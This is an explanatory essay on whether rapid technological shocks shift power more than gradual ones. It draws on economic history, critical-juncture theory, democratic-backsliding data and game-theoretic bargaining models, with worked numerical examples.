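# Do rapid technological shocks redistribute power more than gradual ones?

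## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A technological shock is a change in the methods of production, communication or warfare large enough to alter what people, firms and states can do for or against one another. The power loom, the railway and the internet were all shocks. Economists and historians have long asked who gains from them. A narrower question is whether a change that arrives within a few years redistributes more power than the same change spread over several decades.

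Many people assume that rapid technological shocks redistribute more power than gradual ones. In its strongest form, the claim compares two shocks with the same end point, in which the same skills lose their value, the same costs fall and the same new products come on sale. If one shock takes five years and the other fifty, the five-year shock will strip more power from those who held it beforehand, because defences take time to build. An established firm needs years to buy its rivals or retrain its engineers, and a landed family needs years to move its money into factories and marry its children into industrial families. On this view, they will manage all this and stay in charge if they have fifty years, but not if they have only five.

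A popular version of the claim comes from business writing. Techdirt's *Is The 'Innovator's Dilemma' About To Get Disrupted By 'Big Bang Disruption'?* discusses an article in which established firms are the "collateral damage" of innovations that nobody aimed at them. Twitter is an example. Its developers built it at a hackathon and launched it in 2007, and within a few years it had more than 200 million active users. But most hackathon projects fail, so we cannot use a list of successes like Twitter to estimate how often rapid innovations displace established firms.

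It is about as easy to defend the opposite intuition, that sudden change rewards whoever is already organised. A large employer has cash, lawyers and customers on the first day, while its workers must first find one another and agree on what they want. The classic case is the enclosure of English common land, which the economic historian Karl Polanyi described in *The Great Transformation* (1944). Lords and nobles took over fields that villagers had used by custom, often to graze sheep, and the Crown fought the process from the 1490s to the 1640s. Later historians dismissed the Crown's laws as futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that the delay was itself an achievement, because everything depended on "the time-rate of change compared with the time-rate of adjustment", meaning whether the dispossessed could find other work before they were ruined. On this account, speed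 favoured the landlords. The evidence that the Crown did slow enclosure is fairly thin, however. Polanyi conceded that landlords had their own servants sworn onto juries, and that ploughing a single furrow across a field was sometimes enough to escape a penalty.

The powerful do not always want rapid change. CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025), a commentary on Polanyi, notes that in his account large capitalists and rich elites seek protection from the market just as workers and farmers do. Whether an incumbent gains from rapid change depends on whether it is driving the change or resisting it.

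### Power and its holders

Power is the ability to get one's way when others would prefer something else. It is economic when it rests on wealth or control of a market, political when it rests on offices, votes and laws, and coercive when it rests on force. An incumbent is a person, group, firm or state that held power in a given field before the shock, and an entrant is one that held little or none. A steel magnate who runs for the senate is therefore an incumbent in steel and an entrant in politics.

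Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, further divided political power into *de jure* power, which formal rules such as a constitution confer, and *de facto* power, which a group has regardless of those rules. They attributed de facto power to a group's ability to act together and to its economic resources, which pay for influence and, if necessary, soldiers. The two kinds of power together determine a society's economic rules and its future political rules. The economic rules then determine who will be rich in the next period. This cycle tends to repeat because the rich use their influence to stay rich. A new technology can break it by enriching a different group while the constitution stays the same.

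The enrichment in this scheme does not have to be quick. In the main example that Acemoglu and colleagues give, Atlantic trade and changes in the land market gradually enriched English merchants and landowners over the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which gave them the means to challenge the king. The Civil War of 1642 and the Glorious Revolution of 1688 followed. The Stuarts' defeats are hard to reconcile with the view that gradual change lets incumbents entrench themselves.

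The distinction also helps avoid mistaking a change in the rules for a change in power. *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) uses the American South as an example. After defeat in the Civil War, the planters abruptly lost de jure power as slavery was abolished and freed slaves gained the vote. But the old elite kept its wealth, its schooling and its capacity to organise. It blocked land redistribution, took the vote away again through literacy tests and poll taxes, and maintained a low-wage, repressive economy much like the one before the war. That order lasted until later shocks, including the mechanisation of cotton picking, the migration of black workers to the North and the civil rights movement. Measuring power by the right to vote in 1870 would therefore have greatly overstated how much power the planters had lost.

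### Speed, size, foresight and duration

The size of a technological shock is the total change it causes, and its speed is the share of that total that happens each year. A technology that takes over 40 per cent of an industry's work in four years is faster than one that takes over 40 per cent in twenty years, but the two shocks are the same size. A technology that takes over 80 per cent in twenty years is larger than the second but no faster, because a twentieth of the total happens each year in both cases. People often call a shock "rapid" when they mean that it was large.

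People who call a shock rapid may also mean that it was a surprise. Trade negotiators, by contrast, have produced many changes that were both slow and fully announced. *Tariff Phase-Outs* (Kowalczyk and Davis, 1998) traced how governments came to spread tariff cuts over time. In the Kennedy Round of 1962–67, the parties agreed on a general 50 per cent cut for manufactured goods, which each could make at once or in equal steps over five years. The Tokyo Round spread its cuts over eight annual instalments. Manufacturers could read the schedule and prepare. Incumbents may well cope better with an abrupt change that they have expected for ten years than with a slow one that they fail to notice. If so, foresight would explain the effect that people attribute to gradualness.

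Duration is how long the new conditions last. An incumbent with savings can survive a short shock, even an abrupt one, but a permanent shock will outlast those savings even if it begins gradually.

A technology and its effects can also move at different speeds. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which AI becomes steadily more capable. Where firms combine people and machines, employment changes smoothly too, provided certain conditions on firm size hold. Where firms have already sorted themselves into human-only and machine-only ones, a small further improvement in the machines can wipe out the human-only firms all at once. Effects can also lag behind their cause. American imports from Canada and Mexico kept growing unusually fast for up to a decade after the free trade agreements. In *Phase Out Tariffs, Phase In Trade?*, Lake, Besedes and Kohl checked the treaties' product-by-product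 schedules and found essentially no evidence that the growth lasted so long because tariffs were cut in stages.

### Measuring the speed of adoption

The best-known long-run measure is the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. Records of first use are patchy, so they inferred the lag from the curve of each technology's growth in use. The paper's 2008 version explains that the first few varieties of a new kind of machine raise productivity a great deal and later varieties add less, so growth is steep at first and then flattens. The more sharply the curve is still bending at a given date, the more recently the technology arrived.

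Newer technologies reach countries sooner after they are invented. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, with 117 for mechanical spindles, 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer and 2 for fourth-generation mobile networks. The trend is real, but the exact figures need care. The electric car's lag is 37 years because the count starts from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Recent technologies also can't have long lags yet, and fourth-generation networks first appeared only in 2009.

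For questions about power the adoption lag has a more basic drawback: it dates the arrival of a technology and leaves open how fast the technology then spreads. A country might wait fifty years for the railway and then build its whole network in ten. The steepness of the spread is closer to what matters to an incumbent. Adoption often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the share of eventual users who have adopted by time *t* is

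a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which half have adopted and κ sets the speed. The time from 10 to 90 per cent adoption is then ln 81 / κ, or about 4.4 / κ years. If κ doubles, the transition takes half as long and ends in the same place.

### Turnover and concentration

"Redistributing power" can mean two things. Different people may end up holding it, or more people may. Turnover is the extent to which power passes from its previous holders to others. Concentration is how few hands hold it, whoever they are. Suppose that three firms divide a market, and that a new technology reshuffles them:

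| Firm | Share before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| B | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| C | 10% | 60% | +50 |

Turnover is the sum of the changes in share, ignoring their signs, divided by two because every point that one firm loses another gains. Here it is (30 + 20 + 50) / 2 = 50 points, so half the market has moved between firms. Concentration is the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and near 0 for a market of many tiny firms. It is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 before the shock and 0.46 after it. The former leader has lost half its share, but a customer looking for an alternative to the dominant firm is no better off.

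The same amount of turnover can also accompany either a rise or a fall in concentration. If the shares had gone from 60, 30 and 10 to 80, 15 and 5, turnover would have been 20 points and concentration would have risen to 0.665. If they had gone to 40, 35 and 25 instead, turnover would again have been 20 points, but concentration would have fallen to 0.345.

Something similar to the three-firm market happens in politics. Acemoglu and Robinson use the sociologist Robert Michels's phrase "iron law of oligarchy" for cases in which newcomers oust an elite, sometimes with a popular mandate, and then use the same institutions for their own benefit. They name Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti and Zimbabwe as countries where new rulers governed in the same way as the old ones.

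Both measures are misleading if applied carelessly. If the owners of firm A had quietly bought firm C, the 50 points of turnover would not be a real transfer of power. The length of the period also matters, because some firms rise and fall in any half-century, with or without a shock. A slow change measured over fifty years will therefore show more turnover than a fast one measured over five, for reasons unrelated to either change. A fair comparison requires measuring both after the same number of years.

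### Why history seldom varies speed alone

Incumbents partly decide how fast a new technology spreads. Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, modelled a producer of an old technology who can pay legislators to burden the new one with regulation. If the new technology is far better, customers switch despite the regulation, and it spreads at once. If it is only somewhat better, its speed depends on whether the old producer can afford to pay for the regulation, which costs less where courts are weak and rulers are not elected.

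The historical example is the railway. Imperial China had canals and river boats, so there were boat owners and officials with an interest in water transport. Opponents of the railways blew up bridges, and the authorities withheld permits. By the end of the nineteenth century China had 829 kilometres of track. Portugal, about a hundredth of China's size and about as autocratic for most of the period, had nearly three times as much. It had no navigable rivers and so no canal lobby. Belgium had canals but also a fairly democratic government, and it built railways quickly. Portugal and China differed in other ways too, but in data on 20 technologies in 23 countries, weak courts and unaccountable rulers also slow a technology more when it has an older competitor to displace.

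Simply comparing fast shocks with slow ones can be seriously misleading. Technologies spread fast when the leap is large or the incumbents are weak, and in either case the incumbents would probably have lost at any speed. A historian could therefore find a strong correlation between rapid change and fallen elites even if speed itself had no effect. Entrants also choose their timing. *Disruptive Timing*, a study in *Management Science*, models this choice and finds that good timing can delay the incumbent's response or deter it altogether.

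Comparing industries that faced the same technology is of limited help in testing the claim. Birkinshaw (2023), in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*, points out that the internet drove out established booksellers in the late 1990s, while retail banks added online services to their branches and kept their dominant position in most of the world. The internet's arrival date does not explain this difference.

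### The ideal test

The ideal test would give many similar societies the same total technological change, equally foreseen and equally permanent. Researchers would randomly assign some societies to receive it over five years and others over fifty. Some years after the slowest had finished, they would measure turnover and concentration in each. Nobody can run this experiment, but economists can study it with a theoretical model.

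Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, does so for workers whom AI displaces. Adoption follows the logistic curve above, and the number of jobs eventually lost is the same at every speed. Adoption rises from 10 to 90 per cent in 14.6 years in one case and 4.4 in the other. Displaced workers must pass through a retraining system with limited places. Under the faster path, the yearly flow of displaced workers peaks more than three times as high, the queue for retraining lengthens, and wages dip in the sectors that absorb those who finish. The share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 per cent. Levy Yeyati set the 8 per cent to match existing data, so only the size of the increase is a result. The model puts numbers on Polanyi's comparison of change with adjustment, but it concerns who keeps a job and leaves out the owners and managers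 who might gain or lose power.

In formal models of politics, researchers can vary speed alone, but only within a mechanism they have assumed. Among historical cases, the post-communist reforms come closest to isolating speed. Many countries left central planning at about the same time, some in stages and others through shock therapy, in which governments freed prices and trade all at once. But governments chose their own pace, often under pressure from the old elite. Natural experiments, in which an event affects some places or families and spares others more or less by accident, handle this problem much better. But they usually compare a sudden shock with no shock, not with a slower version of the same change.

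Industry studies cover many technologies that spread at different speeds, and they can count market shares exactly, but they have the same problem as the Chinese railways. Labour-market studies record wages and jobs, from which researchers have to guess at bargaining power. Industrial Britain has rich statistics, including those for the Engels' pause, the decades in which output per worker grew much faster than real wages, but we can't observe what would have happened if Britain had industrialised at half the speed. Political theorists who write about critical junctures, short periods in which choices have unusually lasting effects, tend to pick cases in which something dramatic happened, so they seldom study abrupt changes that had no lasting effect. The ownership records from Russian privatisation are the best material for distinguishing turnover from concentration because they name the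 new owners, but they cover only one privatisation in one country.

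## Political theory: critical junctures and slow institutional change

The idea that power moves mainly in bursts comes from historical institutionalism, a school of political science that studies how rules and organisations form and why they last. Scholars in this school divide history into long periods when institutions persist and short ones when people can remake them. Polanyi had already written of "critical periods" and the "connecting stretches of time" between them. In 1967 Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to a few such episodes. In 1991 Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier argued that the way each Latin American state first brought organised labour into politics shaped its parties and regimes for decades.

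### How a critical juncture works

Critical juncture theory starts from a stable order. People who live under an institution acquire skills, privileges and contacts that are worth little outside it, so even those who dislike it would lose something if it collapsed. Then a war, a slump or a new technology loosens the usual constraints on what anyone can do. For a while several arrangements are feasible, and somebody chooses one. People invest in the new arrangement as they had in the old one, and it becomes harder each year to undo. Political scientists call this path dependence.

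Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely than before or after to affect the outcome of interest. "Relatively short" means short compared with the process that follows. A decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one the next year. Absolute length also matters, because the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely some old constraint is to return. (Bargaining models of politics treat such a period as a temporary chance to extract concessions.) The point about absolute length is the closest the theory comes to the claim that speed redistributes power. If a technology's effects arrive over fifty years, enough of the old constraints may never be loose at the same time.

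But an abrupt collapse is not always a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen use the term "tipping point" for cases where pressure builds steadily until a regime gives way. The regime falls quickly, but that outcome has been growing more likely for years, and there is no short period in which choices matter unusually much.

Economists developed the idea of lock-in with examples such as the QWERTY keyboard. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. One side gets slightly ahead by accident, and everyone else joins it. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that politics rarely works like this, and that real traffic rules didn't develop this way either. After some years of confusion in France, officials imposed a keep-right rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's armies carried the French standard across much of the continent. On their account,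 the choices that matter in a critical juncture are mostly made by people who are already influential, which counts against the expectation that upheaval favours outsiders.

The outcome of a juncture may also be less stable than "lock-in" suggests. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a commentary on the sociologist James Mahoney, distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences, in which a pattern reproduces itself, from reactive ones, which are chains of causally connected events that can reverse the early result. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, describe a typical Latin American case in which a fairly democratic government mobilises the unions and moves left, an authoritarian one moves right, and a later democracy settles near the centre. In such a case, the unions' power after the first few years would have been a very poor guide to where it ended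 up.

Collier and Munck also take up a point about probability from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson. An arrangement with a 95 per cent chance of surviving any given year has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving twenty years. Even at 99 per cent a year, the chance of lasting twenty years is only 82 per cent.

### What decides the direction

When constraints loosen, who gains also depends on other conditions. Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints, from productive conditions, which act while the constraints are loose and send countries in different directions. A technology that bankrupts a landed elite would be a permissive condition. Whether merchants, peasants or generals then take over would depend on productive conditions, such as whether there is a party that can organise peasants.

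Dan Slater and Erica Simmons use the term "critical antecedents" for differences between countries that exist before a common shock and combine with people's decisions during it. Acemoglu and Robinson make a similar argument in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), where a critical juncture is a major event that upsets the existing balance of power and magnifies small institutional differences. The Black Death, for example, made labour scarce across Europe, yet peasants became freer in the west and less free in the east. Two societies in which lords and peasants are almost evenly matched can look alike for centuries, until a shock forces a contest and a slight advantage on one side decides it. On this view, societies move further apart after a larger shock, in directions determined by their earlier differences.

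Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, argues that background conditions often leave political actors room for choice, and uses Thomas Ertman's study of Britain's 1832 Reform Act as an illustration. Demand for parliamentary reform had existed since the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in national emergencies, but for decades it produced no reform. Ertman attributes the breakthrough to decisions taken between 1827 and 1835, especially by the Tory leaders Peel and Wellington. Other scholars see the Act as the end of a long build-up of pressure. The failure of earlier surges of demand supports Ertman's view, but it is hard to show that those surges were as strong as the last one. The disagreement matters here because, if the build-up explains the Act, the speed of the final years is irrelevant.

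A juncture can also end with the old order intact. Capoccia and Kelemen still count an episode as a juncture, which they call a near miss, if people seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it. Capoccia's earlier work on Europe between the world wars covered both democracies that broke down and democracies whose governing elites steered them through a crisis. Studying only the breakdowns would have made the crises look far more destructive than they were. An upheaval also does not reach every institution. A party system may dissolve while the courts, the army and the form of government stay much the same, so a claim that a shock redistributed power has to specify which power.

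### Moving power without a break

A rival group of scholars thinks that the emphasis on rupture misses most of what happens. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, and later Mahoney and Thelen, treat institutions as arenas of continual conflict. Written rules never fit every case, people who dislike a rule apply it loosely, and the coalitions behind it shift. Over time the changes can add up to a transformation. These scholars describe four main routes:

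- Displacement: new rules take the place of old ones, sometimes gradually, as people defect to a competing arrangement.
- Layering: lawmakers add new rules on top of old ones, which changes how the old ones work.
- Drift: lawmakers deliberately leave a rule alone while conditions change around it, so that its effects change.
- Conversion: officials or judges reinterpret an existing rule to serve a new purpose.

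Mahoney and Thelen expect how institutions change to depend on how easily defenders of the existing rules can veto a change, and on how much discretion people have in applying those rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak veto** | Displacement | Conversion |

Drift is the most interesting of these for the distribution of power because it requires no visible act. In 2004 the political scientist Jacob Hacker argued that Americans were bearing more economic risk, even though most of the country's social programmes had survived attempts to cut them, because jobs and families had changed while the programmes had not. In his account, opponents of the welfare state could not win a vote to repeal the programmes, but they weakened them by blocking updates.

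Employers of low-paid workers gained because the federal minimum wage stayed the same while prices rose. Congress raised it to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and then left it there. Consumer prices rose by about half over the next sixteen years, so the wage lost about a third of its purchasing power (1 − 1/1.5 ≈ 0.33).

Drift also complicates the argument about speed, because it depends on how much faster conditions change than the law does. A rapid technological shock opens that gap sooner, so whoever holds a veto gains more from each year of inaction. But rapid change is also easier to notice. If prices had risen by half in two years, Congress would have faced far more pressure to act. Which effect is larger probably varies from law to law.

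### Democratic erosion by steps

The best quantitative evidence on gradual change concerns the decline of democracies. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, observed that classic coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while executive aggrandisement had become more common. In executive aggrandisement, an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one at a time, usually by legal means.

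Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg measured this in 2019, using an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1 and is based on expert assessments. An episode of "autocratisation" begins when a country loses at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the losses total at least 0.1. The method catches slow declines as well as sudden ones. According to a summary by Pulse-Z, coups accounted for 39 per cent of episodes in the first two waves of the twentieth century, foreign invasions for 29 per cent, and self-coups, in which a lawfully chosen leader suddenly abolishes key institutions, for 32 per cent. In the current wave, gradual erosion accounts for 70 per cent. Youngs (2019), introducing a debate among experts on the article, identified this shift to gradual and surreptitious tactics as its most significant claim.

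These shares show which methods would-be autocrats now use, not how much power each method transfers. Coups may have declined because governments that take power in them lose foreign aid and recognition. Bermeo considered the newer forms of backsliding easier to reverse than the old ones. In a 2026 article that Re: Russia discusses, Lindberg likewise found that the present wave is slower than those of the twentieth century and typically does not reach their levels of consolidation and violence. Levitsky and Way, in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, think that the literature has swung from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. The sudden methods therefore probably transferred more power per episode.

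*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey based on the same expert data, counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, with 41 per cent of the world's people. The number had peaked at 50 in 2021. It fell partly because countries such as Russia and Türkiye left the list once their autocrats had consolidated power. Slow erosion can also have lasting effects. Poland's decline began in 2015, and although voters removed the governing party in 2023, the country was still less democratic in 2025 than it had been in 2015.

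A deep decline has typically taken about a decade in this wave, but the United States is an exception. Its score on the broader liberal democracy index, which includes checks on the executive, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, with most of the drop in the final year. Nord and colleagues estimate that a comparable fall took over four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about ten under Narendra Modi in India. Since 2000 only six countries have had a larger one-year drop, five after military coups and one after a self-coup. The experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still relies on the 2024 vote. The US case shows that rapid change can happen without a break in the formal rules. The score for legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 under the same constitution, which Nord and colleagues attribute to Congress having largely ceded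 its role.

### Why steps are hard to resist

Haggard and Kaufman (2021) argue in *Backsliding* that gradual change itself contributes to democratic backsliding, because it strengthens the executive and leaves the opposition disoriented and disorganised. Opponents need to coordinate, since protest is dangerous for a hundred people but fairly safe for a million, and each person wants to know whether others will turn out. Tanks outside parliament alert everyone on the same day. A change to the rules for appointing judges alarms lawyers, and a new tax on newspapers alarms journalists, but neither sets off mass protests.

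Suppose that citizens would revolt against any single measure that removed 10 per cent of the checks on a leader. Ten measures that each removed 3 per cent of the remaining checks would eliminate about a quarter of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26) without provoking a revolt. This works only if people compare the checks left after each measure with those in place just before it. If they compared them with the original checks, they would revolt at the fourth measure, when the total loss passed 10 per cent.

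Each step also makes later ones easier. A leader who controls the courts can close a newspaper at less risk, and with fewer newspapers the public hears less about the next change. For this reason, the political scientist Carolina Plescia counts early action among the key ingredients of recovery (*Democracy Report 2026*, in the University of Vienna's magazine Rudolphina). Arguments that AI might gradually disempower people rely on much the same mechanism.

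Gradual change does not always favour those who want it, though. Capoccia (2016), in *When Do Institutions "Bite"?*, argues that theories of slow change make institutions look too easy to change, and points to incumbents who control the timing of reform. After a scandal, the public can force a reform onto the agenda, but these incumbents can promise action, appoint a committee and delay the decision until public attention moves elsewhere.

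Capoccia's examples come from company law. In France in the 2000s, politicians repeatedly called for regulation after scandals over executive pay, but the government kept referring the matter to industry committees, and no substantial binding limit followed. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, an unusual burst of press interest in shareholders' rights led the government to propose weaker protection for large shareholders. Two years of talks produced a compromise close to the managers' position. By then the press had lost interest, and managers successfully lobbied to keep even the compromise from becoming law.

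Company law is technical and few voters follow it, so these are favourable cases for Capoccia's argument. They still suggest that a sudden shock can be easier to survive than sustained pressure. Capoccia grants that patient campaigners have sometimes transformed deeply entrenched rules, such as those that denied women the vote.

### The problem of circularity

Critical juncture theory risks circularity when it is used to compare sudden and gradual change. Collier and Munck define a critical juncture as a major episode of institutional innovation that takes distinct forms and leaves an enduring legacy, and they add, "no legacy, no critical juncture". Critical junctures therefore always have lasting effects, because an episode without them does not qualify. A scholar who equates critical junctures with sudden shocks makes the importance of sudden shocks true by definition.

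Collier and Munck's main safeguard is to distinguish shocks from critical junctures. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the juncture, if there was one, was the overhaul of American law that followed. This distinction leaves open how often shocks lead to junctures. Some large shocks do not. The Great Depression, for example, did not directly contribute to the labour politics that Collier and Collier traced in Latin America.

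Collier and Munck also ask scholars to treat each supposed juncture as a hypothesis and test it against "constant causes", which produce the same result again each year. Latin American miners and oil workers in isolated settlements often went on strike, so a country with many such settlements might have militant unions for decades, whatever its government did when it first legalised unions.

It is also hard to judge the lasting effects of recent changes. Kenneth Roberts argues that the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s were a critical juncture for Latin American party systems, but Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman reply that it is too early to know.

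Capoccia and Kelemen's definition avoids circularity because it depends on how much choices could have mattered. It therefore includes near misses, in which change was possible but did not happen. But researchers cannot directly observe what could have happened, so they have to reconstruct from archives which options decision-makers had and how close they came to choosing a different one.

These precautions make individual case studies more trustworthy, but they do not show that sudden shocks shift more power than slow changes do. To test that, researchers would need a list of shocks and a list of slow changes, both compiled without regard to their outcomes. Collier and Munck also allow that a juncture may consist of small steps over an extended period, so proving that a juncture occurred would not always be evidence that speed matters.

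### Amount and direction

If the theory is right, a rapid shock should mainly widen the range of outcomes. Suppose that the share of power held by entrants is equally likely to rise or fall, and that the shifts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average size of a shift, ignoring its sign, is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. If σ is 5 percentage points in an ordinary decade and 15 in a juncture, the average shift grows from 4 points to 12, while the average gain for entrants is zero in both cases. Rapid shocks would therefore appear to redistribute three times as much power if we measured only the size of the shifts, and none if we measured only their average direction.

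In practice the odds are seldom even, because they depend on small existing differences and on who can act while the constraints are loose. The popular claim that rapid disruption breaks the powerful therefore holds only if the shock also deprives them of the means to respond, including control over the timetable. A slump that ruins landowners may do this, but one that ruins their tenants and leaves the landowners in charge of parliament will probably strengthen the landowners.

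Neither school offers a general rule about whether institutional change concentrates power. Layering and shifting coalitions can spread power more widely over several decades, and a military coup can concentrate it overnight. Democratic erosion, however, consistently concentrates power without any turnover, because the person who gains it already holds office.

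## Formal models: when a sudden shift changes who rules

A crisis that briefly strengthens one side need not change who rules, because the other side could pay it not to fight. Riots, coups and wars destroy wealth, so some payment should usually leave both sides better off than fighting would. Economists and political scientists often attribute the failure of such bargains to a commitment problem. Both sides would gain if one promised to pay later and kept its word, but both know it will have no reason to do so once the danger has passed. Game theorists have used this idea to explain why elites extend the vote, why declining powers start wars and why rulers block technologies that would enrich their countries.

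### A brief threat and the vote

In the nineteenth century, European elites gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that the elites did this because they feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise of future redistribution.

In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. At the start of each period, everyone learns whether the poor can revolt. The probability that they can is q, regardless of what happened before. The elite then either extends the vote permanently or keeps power and sets a tax to fund transfers to the poor. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the rich with nothing. When the poor cannot revolt, a ruling elite pays them nothing. The amount it can pay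 in any one period is also limited, because people switch to untaxed work at home if taxes rise too far.

Suppose that the largest possible transfer is worth 1 to the poor and a revolt is worth 5. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payment next period counts for 0.9 of the same payment today. If the elite keeps power, the poor can get at most 1 now and 1 in each later period in which they could revolt. The value of this is

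1 + 0.9q + 0.9²q + 0.9³q + … = 1 + 9q

If the threat recurs with probability 0.9, the promise is worth 9.1 and the poor prefer it to revolt. The elite can pay less, since transfers of 0.55 in each threatened period are worth 5. If the threat recurs with probability 0.1, the largest transfers are worth only 1.9, which is too little to prevent a revolt. Transfers alone can prevent one only if q, the probability that the threat recurs, is at least 4/9. The vote is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 because it lets the poor set the tax in every period.

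So once a threat arrives, poor people who can rarely revolt get 10, while those who can revolt at almost any time get 5. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might explain why Germany's elite built a welfare state and kept control of the government, even though the country had the largest left-wing party in Europe. The elites of Britain and France extended the franchise, although labour was less organised there. Germany became a democracy in 1919, after its army had collapsed. The comparison fits the model, but it rests on a few countries that differed in many other ways.

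The outcome depends on how soon the threat will pass, not how fast it arrived. Slow change also matters. Acemoglu and Robinson extended the model to a growing economy in which only the rich can afford to invest, so inequality widens and there is more to seize. Suppose this raises the value of revolt from 5 to 8 while the largest transfer stays at 1. Transfers are then enough only if the threat recurs with a probability of at least 7/9. If it recurs half the time, the elite can promise transfers worth only 5.5. That would have prevented a revolt before, but now the elite must offer the vote. Decades of gradual enrichment can therefore make it possible for a brief crisis to shift power.

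An elite that redistributes early may avoid this. Around 1950, as communism advanced in Asia, South Korea's government redistributed half of the country's farmland, and Taiwan's government redistributed about a quarter. Both countries remained fairly equal and democratised only much later.

The result depends heavily on the limit on transfers. An elite that could hand over assets worth 5 on the day of the threat would never need to extend the vote. The vote must also bring the promised gains, which it failed to do in the American South, an example Acemoglu and Robinson return to in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*. If the old elite could still block more than half of the transfers that a democratic majority voted for, the vote would be worth less than 5 and would not prevent a revolt.

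Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later issued a correction to their central proposition. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction in the *Journal of Politics*, treats democratisation as a matter of degree. Under the numbers above, the simple argument also has a gap. If the poor expect the elite to extend the vote at the next threat, that prospect is worth about 4.7 to them today, even when threats are rare. Adding a transfer of 1 makes waiting worth 5.7, compared with 5 for revolt, so the elite can put off reform. But it can't do so every time, because the poor will wait only if they think the elite is at least 69 per cent likely to extend the vote at the next threat.

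### A foreseen shift and the decision to fight

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, showed that models of coups, civil wars and wars between states have a common structure. Two sides divide a stream of income but cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use force to lock in a share, but doing so destroys some of the income, and the share each could lock in changes over time.

Suppose an incumbent and an entrant must divide an income of 1 in each of six periods. If either side fights, half of all the remaining income is lost and the winner takes the rest. The incumbent's chance of winning is 0.8 today and will eventually fall to 0.3. Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the incumbent. If it keeps the peace, it can take at most today's income of 1. After that, assume the entrant makes the offers and never offers more than the incumbent could get by fighting.

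If the incumbent's chance of winning drops to 0.3 next period, fighting then will be worth 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, so peace is worth 1.75 in total and the incumbent fights today. If the chance instead falls by 0.1 each period, fighting next period will be worth 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, so peace is worth 2.75 and the incumbent makes concessions gradually.

The fight is wasteful for both sides. The entrant expects only 0.6 from fighting, compared with 4.25 from peace, so it would willingly promise the incumbent an extra 0.65 later. But the incumbent knows that the entrant will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong.

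The outcome changes if nobody foresees the sudden drop. The incumbent then keeps the peace in the first period because it expects to be just as strong in the second, and it discovers the drop too late.

| Shift in power | Incumbent's response | Incumbent expects | Entrant expects | Lost in fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and foreseen | Fights at once | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Sudden and unforeseen | Yields after the drop | 1.75 | 4.25 | 0 |
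| Gradual | Yields in steps | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0 |

(The second row shows what each side actually gets, not what it expected.) The entrant therefore gets the most from a sudden shift that nobody foresaw and the least from one that everybody foresaw. A foreseen shift provokes a fight that the incumbent has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and after that fight the shift in power never takes place.

These figures depend on who makes the offers. If the incumbent made them, it could keep up to 4.25 after a sudden shift and would not need to fight. Powell therefore looked for a condition that makes fighting certain whoever makes the offers. It depends on the bargaining surplus, which is what would be left over if each side received what it could lock in today. If the amount the rising side could lock in by force grows by more than this surplus from this period to the next, no peaceful division can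 satisfy both sides.

In the example the surplus is 3, the amount that fighting would destroy. If fighting destroyed only a tenth of the income, the surplus would be 0.6. A sudden shift would then raise what the entrant could lock in from 1.08 to 3.15 (an increase of 2.07), and fighting would be certain. The gradual shift would raise it only to 1.35 (an increase of 0.27), and peace would be possible. Sudden shifts are more dangerous when fighting destroys less, because there is a smaller surplus to bargain over.

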